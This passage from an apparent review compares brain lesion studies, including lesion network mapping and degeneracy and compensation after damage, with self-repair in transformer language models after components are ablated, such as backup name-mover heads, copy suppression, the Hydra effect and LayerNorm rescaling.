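Adjusting for lesion size helped considerably in the all-or-nothing case, so Nachev's warning was too strong there, but it made little difference in the graded case. The Shapley method did much better in both, but it was less reliable when damage and deficit were less closely linked. In the all-or-nothing case with two redundant areas, Zavaglia and colleagues added noise by letting some patients keep the function despite losing both areas, as might happen if other regions compensated. The share that the Shapley method assigned to the wrong areas rose from 12% to 23% with 10%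 noise, and to 53% with 50% noise. For the other multivariate method, which measures how much worse a prediction gets when it leaves out an area, that share rose from 1% to 95% with only 10% noise.

These results do not independently confirm those of Mah and colleagues, because both studies used the same scans and share an author, Nachev. Zavaglia and colleagues cite two other comparisons that were less favourable to multivariate methods. One found no clear advantage, and in the other a multivariate method also shifted its maps along the blood vessels.

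### When random lesions give the same map

Some deficits don't correspond to any single location. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes, for example, that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the structure most closely associated with memory. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced lesion network mapping in 2015 to explain such cases. Its premise is that lesions in different places can cause the same symptom by disrupting the same network.

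The method uses brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, which show how strongly activity in each region correlates with activity in every other. Researchers look up the correlations for each patient's damaged region, then combine the results across patients to find regions that most of the lesions are connected to. More than 200 papers have used the method, and at least seven clinical trials rely on its maps, some to choose where to stimulate the brain.

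In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the whole procedure amounts to adding up rows of one matrix. Let C(i, r) be the average correlation between regions i and r in the healthy scans, and let mₛ be the set of regions damaged in patient s, with |mₛ| the number of regions in it. The value of the map at region r is then

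map(r) = Σₛ (1 / |mₛ|) Σ C(i, r), where the inner sum runs over the regions i in mₛ.

The matrix C is the same for every symptom. The patients' lesions determine only which rows go into the sum, and if the lesions are scattered widely enough, the result approaches the sum of all the rows.

A brain with four regions shows how this happens (the numbers are again invented). Region H is a hub whose activity correlates at 0.6 with each of the other three regions, which correlate at only 0.1 with one another. Every region correlates at 1 with itself. If one patient has a lesion in region 1 and another in region 2, the average of their maps is 0.55 in regions 1 and 2, 0.1 in region 3 and 0.6 in H. The hub has the highest value although neither patient has any damage there. It would also have the highest value for a different symptom caused by lesions in regions 2 and 3.

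With the real matrix, maps from 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for these studies, correlated at more than 0.62 with the sum of all its rows. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also shuffled published lesions around the brain and reran the method. For several conditions, including addiction and epilepsy, the shuffled lesions gave nearly the same map as the real ones, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.95.

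Van den Heuvel and colleagues then re-analysed 102 maps from 72 studies. The average correlation between maps, ignoring sign, was 0.40, so press reports of a "nearly identical" map for any condition overstated the finding. Of the 102 maps, 78 significantly resembled the sum of all rows. Their stronger evidence is that 70 of the 78 maps for which they had lesion data did not differ significantly from what random synthetic lesions produce, even by a lenient standard.

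They also reported that nine basic properties of the matrix explained 93% of the variation within the maps for which they had lesion data. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the nine properties include several of the brain's main networks, and they can explain two maps well even when those maps involve different networks.

### The defence

The method's developers replied that they already knew about the problem and had ways to deal with it. Boes told The Transmitter, in *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, that researchers can compare patients with a well-matched group whose maps share the same general pattern, and can test whether a map predicts symptoms in new patients. In February, Shan Siddiqi and Fox posted a re-analysis of their own data, which they say supports the method. They object that the critique left out specificity testing, which compares the lesions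 behind one symptom with lesions behind others (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Fox conceded that the developers had never published clear instructions for the analysis.

Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from one matrix. The critique argues that specificity testing adds little independent information, because the comparison group, a large mixture of lesions from other disorders, itself produces something close to the sum of all the matrix's rows. Askham also mentions a 2020 study in which lesion network maps failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

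Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, offer the most informative reply, because their method compares real lesions with randomly placed ones. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap. They kept a region on the map only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the repositioned ones were. Regions remained on the maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, including the hippocampus for amnesia. No regions remained for migraine, for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions, or for 100 synthetic lesions, although all three had shown high overlap before the test.

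Cui and colleagues' results make it hard to dismiss every map the method has produced, but they also support the critique's main objection, because the usual procedure had given a convincing map for lesions with nothing in common. If a map survives the test, the positions of the lesions matter, but the connectivity data may add nothing to those positions. For example, lesions that cause visual deficits presumably lie mostly in the visual system, which a researcher could see without a network map.

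### Equally large, irrelevant damage

A claim about location needs a comparison with equally large damage elsewhere. Van den Heuvel's shuffled lesions and Cui's repositioned ones extend this rule from single lesions to whole maps. Comparing an effect with zero is not enough. When van den Heuvel and colleagues ran 50 synthetic lesions through the standard software, an average of 64% of voxels passed a common threshold for being connected to the lesion. Some researchers already follow the rule. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compares 21 cases of bodily symptoms with 97 lesions that caused no such symptoms, and with random locations containing the same number of voxels.

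Matching patients by the size of their damage may still not show which area is responsible. In the example with areas A and B, B would still have looked responsible even if the thirty patients without the deficit had had equally large strokes. Only patients who had lost B and kept A could have ruled B out, and strokes seldom cause that pattern of damage. In a language model, an experimenter can ablate one suspected component and leave the other intact. The experimenter can also ablate random sets of components, as Li and Subramani did, to check for a general effect of damage.

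## Redundancy, degeneracy and compensation in brains

Even when researchers have correctly identified the part of a brain that produces a behaviour, an animal or patient may still be capable of the behaviour without that part. Neuroscientists have three explanations for this, which they often conflate. The brain may already contain several copies of the same structure, any of which can do the job (redundancy), or structurally different parts that can produce the same output (degeneracy). Or the remaining parts may change after the damage and restore some of the lost function (compensation). Any of the three could make false the premise that nothing else can produce a behaviour once the part is gone.

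### Copies and alternatives

The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguish redundancy from degeneracy in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). Redundant elements are identical and perform the same function, while degenerate elements differ in structure but can still perform the same function. "Degenerate" doesn't imply decay here; physicists first used the word for different states of an atom that have the same energy, as Bernard explains in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* (2023).

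The standard example of degeneracy is the genetic code. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids, and a gene specifies each one with a codon, a group of three DNA letters. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 stand for amino acids, and most amino acids have more than one. Leucine has six, and a mutation that turns one leucine codon into another leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. But the choice of codon can still affect how much protein a cell makes, as Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel reported in 2013 for bacteria short of the amino acid in question.

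Reading aloud is also degenerate if people have both a whole-word route and a spelling-rule route, as the cases of KT and WB suggest. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues point out in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (2021) that someone who loses one route can still read a regular word such as "mint" by the other. But only regular words can be read by either route, so KT would have seemed unimpaired on a test of regular words alone.

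*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) treats partial overlap in function as the defining feature of degenerate parts, which are interchangeable under some conditions and do different things under others. For example, cells can break down glucose by two chemical pathways that can substitute for each other, although their effects are not identical.

Partial overlap also lets components indirectly relieve shortages in tasks they cannot do themselves. Whitacre imagines a set of agents that can each do two tasks, but only one at a time. If task 1 is short of agents, one that can do tasks 1 and 2 moves over from task 2, and a spare agent from task 3 that can also do task 2 takes its place. Identical copies, by contrast, can only help with their own task. This illustration is not evidence about brains, but it suggests that a search for parts resembling the damaged one may miss some that help replace it.

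### Measuring overlap

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a numerical measure of each property in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999). They feed random noise into some of a network's elements and calculate the mutual information between those elements and the network's output, meaning the number of bits you learn about one by observing the other. If nothing else in the network varies, any shared information must come from the chosen elements' influence on the output.

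Let I(k) be the average mutual information for groups of k elements, in a network with n elements. Then

redundancy = n × I(1) − I(n)

degeneracy = Σ [I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)], summed over k from 1 to n.

Redundancy is the sum of the elements' separate influences minus their joint influence. Degeneracy compares the influence of groups of each size with the share they would have if the elements did not overlap.

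In an invented example, three panels have two light switches each, and several panels may control the same lamp, as in a stairwell with a switch on each floor. Flipping any of a lamp's switches always turns it on or off. If noise flips the switches of some panels at random, each lamp that those panels control contributes one bit, so I(k) is the average number of lamps that k panels control.

In the first arrangement, each panel controls two lamps of its own. In the second, the panels share three lamps, A, B and C. One panel controls A and B, another controls B and C, and the third controls C and A. In the third arrangement, all the panels control the same two lamps.

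| Arrangement | I(1) | I(2) | I(3) | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lamps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping lamps | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Identical panels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

For the overlapping panels, redundancy is 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, and degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 3) = 2. The identical panels have the same degeneracy, so degeneracy alone doesn't distinguish copies from alternatives. Comparing it with redundancy helps, because exact copies always have a degeneracy of half their redundancy, while the overlapping panels have more than half.

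Removing any one panel leaves every lamp working in both the overlapping and the identical arrangement. The two arrangements differ only after a second panel is removed, which leaves one lamp out of reach in the overlapping arrangement but none in the identical one.

These measures are hard to use on anything as large as a brain. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, note that there are about 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide a network of 100 elements in two, and that the redundancy measure gives a single number without identifying the redundant elements. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, found another problem in simulated networks of ten on/off units. Cutting connections at first appeared to increase degeneracy, because an isolated unit's output never changes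 and the measure can't distinguish a constant output from a robust one. When they made every unit flip at random occasionally, cutting connections reduced degeneracy, as expected.

### Degeneracy as uncertainty

Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, redefine both terms. They start from a theory in which the brain infers the hidden causes of its sensations, including the causes of its own actions. Let P(s) be the probability it assigns to a cause s before an observation, and Q(s) the probability afterwards. Then

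degeneracy = −Σ Q(s) ln Q(s)

redundancy = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)].

Here, degeneracy is the remaining uncertainty about the cause after an observation, and redundancy is how far the observation shifted the probabilities of the possible causes. Suppose a cup has been lifted, and beforehand the left and right hands were equally likely to be used. If the observation doesn't show which hand lifted it, degeneracy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and redundancy is zero. If the observation clearly shows that the right hand did, degeneracy is zero and redundancy is about 0.69.

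Sajid and colleagues then simulated people who hear one of four words and repeat it, and tested the effects of two lesions. One weakened the link between the model's internal states and the feedback on its answers. The other weakened its ability to keep track of the word it had heard. They ran 50 simulated patients for ten trials under each condition. With either lesion alone, patients still gave the right word at least about 70% of the time. With both, they were right about 26% of the time, which is close to guessing.

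The single lesions still caused harm. The feedback lesion greatly worsened the model's predictions of what it would sense, while its spoken answers stayed fairly good. Scoring only the answers would have missed most of this damage.

The simulation shows that two lesions can do far more harm together than either does alone. It is weaker evidence about alternative routes, because the lesions affected two different steps of the task rather than two ways of doing the same step. Sajid and colleagues say they hope to model multiple pathways between regions in future work. Their measure of degeneracy also doesn't count backups. In the version of the model without superfluous connections, it rose from 1.3 with no lesions to 4.3 with both, when performance was worst. The measure rose because damage made the model more uncertain, and it includes uncertainty whether or not that comes from having several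 workable options.

### Functions with no necessary area

*Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (2002), by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who also worked on the 2020 simulation, explains how degeneracy can mislead lesion studies. Suppose either of two systems can perform a task. A patient who has lost one system performs the task with the other, so a neurologist who studies one patient with each loss will conclude that neither system is needed. Only a patient who has lost both will show a deficit, and researchers who consider one area at a time have no reason to look for such patients.

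Scans of healthy people show the system that those people happen to use, so they don't settle the matter. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018), researchers had hoped that lesions would reveal which areas are necessary for a task and that scans would reveal which are sufficient. Degeneracy undermined this plan, since a task may have no single area that is both necessary and sufficient. In the paper's example, people can remember that two items belong together by storing them as a single unit or as two linked items, and the second strategy is more likely to use the hippocampus. Whether a study finds a role for the hippocampus can therefore depend on which strategy its participants use.

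Individuals can differ internally even when they behave the same way. Bernard describes two simulated versions of a small network that drives a rhythm in the crustacean gut. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built them in 2004 with very different electrical properties and connections, yet the two produce nearly the same rhythm. A drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel might disturb the first network and do nothing to the second. Bernard warns that the average effect over many animals may therefore be a misleading guide to the effect on any particular animal.

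This argument shows that a function may lack a necessary area, not that every function does. Bernard accepts that some elements are probably indispensable, and cites a 1999 study in which Elizabeth Winzeler and colleagues deleted yeast genes one at a time. Of the 2,026 genes they deleted, 17% were essential for survival in a rich growth medium.

The brain cannot fully compensate for the loss of some areas. People who lose the primary visual cortex on one side become blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Some sight may return in the first few months, but any blindness that remains after that is usually permanent. Most visual information passes through this area to reach the rest of the cortex, and no other route can carry enough of it to restore normal sight.

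HM is a more complicated example. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both sides of his brain, and his amnesia lasted until his death in 2008, so 55 years were not enough for other regions to take over from the two sides. But patients who lose this tissue on only one side rarely become so severely amnesic. HM therefore had a combined lesion of the kind that Price and Friston recommend looking for.

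A bottleneck such as the visual cortex is a promising target for a lasting removal, but removing it is unlikely to affect only one ability. Destroying the visual cortex in one hemisphere abolishes nearly all conscious sight on the opposite side, because everything that depends on that information fails together. A developer would need to find a bottleneck in the model that serves the unwanted behaviour and little else.

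### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

Compensation takes time, so the effect of losing a brain area can depend on how long afterwards researchers test the animal. They can switch off an area for seconds or minutes with light or drugs, and compare the result with that of a permanent lesion. Several experiments have found that permanently destroying an area does less harm than briefly switching it off.

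Risa Kawai and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart (*Motor cortex is required for learning but not for executing a motor skill*, 2015). Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. The experimenters then destroyed the motor cortex and let the rats recover. On the first day back in training, the rats performed their old sequences with no discernible change. Rats that had lost the motor cortex before training never learned such sequences.

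Timothy Otchy and colleagues, from the same laboratory, showed that temporarily inactivating the motor cortex severely disrupted this kind of learned movement (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). They found the same contrast in zebra finches, where silencing Nif, a small area of the songbird brain, degraded song, but song recovered within days after permanent lesions of Nif.

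Otchy and colleagues conclude that suddenly silencing an area can make it seem more important than it is. Silencing Nif disturbed activity in HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and helps to control song. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC's activity and the song returned to normal over the same few days. In their interpretation, HVC could support the song without Nif but needed time to adjust to the missing input. Such a disruption in a connected area is a form of diaschisis.

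The opposite reading is that permanent lesions understate an area's role, because other parts of the brain compensate for the loss before researchers test the animal. Kate Hong and colleagues found some support for this in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex* (2018). They trained mice to detect an object with their whiskers and respond with a lever. Both silencing and destroying the area of cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers impaired the mice at first, but mice with lesions had fully recovered by the next session. Recovery depended on experience with the task, and early practice after the lesion helped.

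The role of practice suggests that these mice relearned the task, which favours the second reading. But mice that lost the area before any training learned the task normally, so other structures could evidently support it from the start. Relearning is a harder explanation to apply to Kawai's rats, because they performed well on their first day back, though their remaining circuits could still have readjusted during the break, as HVC did.

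A scientist who wants to know what an area does in an intact brain has to decide between the two readings, but either one gives a developer who wants to remove a behaviour reason to worry, because the behaviour came back.

Most ablation experiments on language models resemble sudden silencing, because the model's weights stay fixed and the only compensation is self-repair within a single run. If part of the measured loss comes from disruption of intact components, a little further training might reverse it, much as the finches recovered their song within a few days. Kawai's results also suggest that a part essential for learning a behaviour may no longer be needed to perform it, in which case ablating that part after training would not remove the behaviour.

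### Switching to another system

The reading-aloud example comes from a 2021 paper by Sajid and colleagues that simulates such recoveries. Their model had two systems for repeating words, a reliable one that it used by default and a less precise alternative. They damaged the systems in four ways and followed each version for 1,000 trials, repeating every simulation ten times. The undamaged model made no errors.

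With the default system completely disconnected and the alternative intact, performance dropped sharply in the first 50 trials. It then partly recovered and settled at 51% correct by trial 400, although the experimenters had prevented the model from relearning its connections. Performance improved because the default system no longer provided any useful evidence, so after some wrong answers the model inferred that it should switch to the alternative.

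With partial damage to both systems, the model did better at first because the default system still partly worked, but its accuracy stayed at about 43%. It could no longer identify which system to rely on. In another version, Sajid and colleagues disconnected the default system, impaired the model's ability to keep track of the word, and allowed relearning. That version was right only 29% of the time, even though its connections slowly moved back towards their healthy values. When both systems were partially damaged, adding the same impairment made performance worse, again despite relearning.

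Sajid and colleagues conclude that incomplete damage to both systems is much more harmful in the long term than complete loss of the default. Their figures support this only weakly, since the 95% confidence interval around the 51% runs from 39% to 61% and includes 43%. Still, completely disabling the preferred route can trigger a switch to the other one, so complete removal may activate an alternative that partial removal leaves unused.

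### Naming objects after a stroke

The largest recent test of these ideas in patients concerns the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with much of the cortex. Earlier studies found that 12% to 19% of people have trouble naming objects after a stroke there, often only briefly. Zhang, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Object Naming After Thalamic Damage*, suspected that other regions compensate for the damage. If so, thalamic damage alone should cause no lasting problem, but it should make naming worse in patients who have also lost other regions involved in it.

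Zhang and colleagues studied 550 people who had had a stroke in the left hemisphere at least six months earlier. Each person named 24 pictures, and 284 of them (52%) had impaired naming. The researchers mapped the responsible damage in several rounds, for a reason that follows from Price and Friston's argument. If damage to either of two regions can impair naming, many impaired patients will have an intact region A and many others an intact region B, which weakens the statistical link with both. In the first round, the researchers identified a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. They then left out everyone with more than 10% of that region damaged and repeated the analysis on the remaining 287 patients. This time they identified a second region, which included the insula (a fold of cortex beneath the surface), several deeper structures and part of the thalamus. They found no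 further regions in a third round, with 180 patients.

Naming was impaired in 11% of patients with neither region damaged, 42% with only the deeper region damaged, 66% with only the temporoparietal region damaged, and 78% with both damaged. The last figure may look like evidence that the regions back each other up, but it is about what one would expect if each simply carried its own risk. In that case, the chance of escaping impairment with both regions damaged would be

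(21/61) × (69/118) / (126/141) ≈ 0.23,

where the fractions are the shares of patients with unimpaired naming after damage to the temporoparietal region only, the deeper region only, and neither. That predicts impairment in about 77% of patients with both regions damaged, almost exactly the observed rate.

The insula and a nearby bundle of nerve fibres, both in the deeper region, are better candidates for backing each other up. Zhang and colleagues looked at damage to these structures in the 118 patients whose temporoparietal region was spared.

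| Damage | Patients | Impaired naming |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26 | 23% |
| Fibre bundle only | 23 | 26% |
| Insula only | 18 | 28% |
| Both | 51 | 63% |

Damage to either one made almost no difference, while damage to both more than doubled the rate. If the two risks were separate, the rate after damage to both would be only about 31%. This fits the pattern Price and Friston described, in which a combined lesion reveals a deficit that single lesions mostly do not. But two of the groups are small, and patients with damage to both may simply have had larger strokes. Ruling that out would require comparing them with patients whose strokes were equally large but spared one of the two.

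The thalamus showed no such pattern. None of the fourteen patients with damage only there had impaired naming. Thalamic damage also did not worsen naming in patients who had lost other regions, once the analysis accounted for the damage to those regions. So the results fit the first half of the hypothesis but not the second, which would have pointed to compensation between the thalamus and other naming regions.

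A sample of fourteen patients is too small to rule out a lasting effect. Even if the true rate of impairment were 19%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no cases. The lesions were also small, with a median volume of 0.9 cubic centimetres, and usually destroyed only part of any subdivision of the thalamus. The surviving tissue may have been enough to support naming, which would be redundancy, or a different network may have taken over, which would be degeneracy. It is also possible that the damaged tissue never mattered for naming, and that the early difficulties came from fatigue or other general effects of a stroke. Zhang and colleagues tested their patients a median of more than two years after the stroke, and propose following patients from the first days onwards to separate these explanations.

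## Backup heads and self-repair in transformers

Wang and colleagues came across the first known case of self-repair while checking their explanation of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

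### The name movers and their backups

A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together carry out most of this procedure. Some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it causes a third group to attend less to "John". The three heads in this group, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

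Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and the model's preference for "Mary", measured by the logit difference, fell by only 5%. The model should have lost most of that preference if these heads alone supplied the answer. The researchers searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output and found others performing the same function. They called the eight strongest backup name movers.

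In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to follow the subject of each clause.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated the experiment and measured a somewhat larger drop of 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

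From the first ablation alone, a researcher would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. A developer trying to stop the model from finding the right name would at least have seen the ablation fail, because the backup heads respond to it on the same prompts.

### Heads that push the answer down

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the logit of the correct name, and called them negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out what one of these heads does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come next. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained, averaged over a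 large sample of web text.

Because the negative head responds to a prediction, it suppresses less when the prediction is weaker. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative head subtracts 1 in response (the numbers are invented). Without the name movers, the negative head has nothing to suppress, so the difference falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other component has taken over the name movers' job.

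To find out how much of the self-repair works this way, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. If x is a head's contribution before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

share = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads).

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the later heads' total response. This figure doesn't measure how much of the name movers' effect that response restored. If a negative head went from −2 to −1 and a backup head from 0 to 1.5, the negative head's share would be 1 / 2.5, or 40%, whether the name movers had contributed 3 logits or 30.

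Most of the remaining self-repair came from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. The negative heads respond partly to the name movers' prediction of the name. Removing that prediction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in the output, but McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what.

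Negative heads, which suppress predictions, can also have backups. McDougall and colleagues removed the first negative head's output from the input of later components but left its direct effect on the logits in place. This made the model's predictions worse, but only about half as much if the second negative head still received the first one's output. This suggests that the second head suppresses more without that input, because predictions the first head would have weakened reach it at full strength.

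### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backup behaviour. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. A network trained this way might well learn to keep working when parts are missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They then compared the direct effect of every later layer with its value in the intact model.

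In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the direct effect of the heads in layer 20 grew. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other attention layers hardly changed, but late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. A large model recalling facts therefore responded in the same two ways as GPT-2 small did when choosing names.

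Ablating a middle layer triggered the strongest compensation, which restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but mostly by depriving later layers of input, since early layers have almost no direct effect to replace. The last layers have few components after them that could compensate.

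Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still increase it in models trained that way. McDougall and colleagues found only weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, a family of open models trained without dropout. But unlike GPT-2, Pythia uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to produce logits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

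Choosing between two names and recalling facts are narrow tasks, and a whole layer is a large thing to remove. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, covers single heads on a million tokens of the varied text that Pythia learned from. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect,

where the logit is that of the token that really comes next. For the head in their earlier example, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result for a head that was helping means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

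"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, mostly for heads in later layers. On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still did some harm. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens. Later components could leave the loss of a head almost unrepaired on one token, but overcompensate on another so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with a large direct effect, the size of that effect hardly predicted how much harm ablation did.

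An ablation that works on the test prompts, because later components happen to compensate little there, may therefore fail on a prompt nobody tried.

Some of the compensation comes from MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons, which act roughly like negative heads in attention layers. In their illustration, an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

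A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B on tokens where it had a large direct effect, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of that effect in over 40% of cases. But the neuron varied from token to token. For a head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A developer therefore can't block this kind of compensation by finding the responsible neurons on one prompt and ablating them too.

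### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after ablating heads in Pythia's last layer, where no later head or neuron can compensate. This self-repair comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream just before the model computes its logits. LayerNorm divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, so a shorter vector is divided by a smaller number.

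Let r be the final residual stream and w the column of the output matrix that belongs to the right token, so that

logit = (r·w) / S.

Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by some vector d, and the divisor becomes S′. The new logit is

(r·w + d·w) / S′ = (S / S′) × (logit + ΔDE),

where ΔDE = (d·w) / S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

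Δlogit = (S / S′ − 1) × logit + (S / S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 15, the ratio S / S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's part.

The LayerNorm divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it leaves a shorter vector. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. With zero ablation, the rescaling could even raise the correct token's logit, even though the removed head had supported that token.

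This kind of repair does little to preserve the model's choice of answer, because it multiplies every logit by the same number and so can never change which token comes first. Suppose a rival token in the same example has a logit of 13, to which the ablated head contributes nothing, so that the right token leads by 2 before the ablation. If the divisor stayed the same, the lead would fall to 1.5. With the rescaling, the logits become 14.79 and 13.26, and the lead is 1.53. Rescaling therefore raises the right token's logit by 0.29 but its lead by only 0.03.

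Estimates of LayerNorm's importance therefore depend on what researchers measure. Rushing and Nanda measured single logits and estimated its average contribution at around 30% of a head's direct effect. They regard that figure as a rough indication because they counted only the tokens on which each head mattered most and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without that limit, a few extreme values dominate the average.

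Rescaling explains less in studies that measure the difference between two answers' logits. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Self-repair restored 0.97 logits of the logit difference, and rescaling accounted for about 0.14 logits of that. In the true-or-false task that Ahmad and colleagues used to place ablations on a dose scale, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

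Whether an ablation appears to help or harm the answer can depend on the measure. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that in the smallest GPT-2, the raw logit and the lead gave opposite results in up to 45% of cases. The lead is usually the better measure for a developer who cares which words the model produces.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of how self-repair changes with model size. They gave the same name-completion task to six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, they zeroed the outputs of enough name-copying heads to remove a direct effect of about 0.8 logits, and measured how far the logit difference actually fell. In a further run, they froze the main backup heads and two suppressing heads at their normal output so that these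 heads could not respond.

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired | Fall with responses frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

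The three smallest models did slightly better after the ablation, so their falls are negative. The two largest recovered only about a third of the loss.

One reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. Backup heads still matter at 12 billion parameters, since freezing them alone increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88, but the remaining attention heads together restored only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that more heads respond in large models and that some of their changes cancel out, but they have not tested this.

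Large models can still repair themselves. McGrath and colleagues' model has about as many parameters as the second-largest Pythia, and it recovered about 70% of the loss at its middle layers. But they ablated whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single logit, so the two figures aren't comparable. Gupta and colleagues' trend rests on one task, and it may not continue in models much larger than 12 billion parameters. The trend does show that developers can't assume an ablation will have the same effect in a larger model as in a small one.

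### Switching on, or already connected

Ahmad and colleagues argue that, despite the name, backup components don't switch on when another component fails. Ordinary ablations can't settle the question because they only compare the model with and without the ablated component. In both states, a backup that switches on can look the same as one that responds in proportion to its input.

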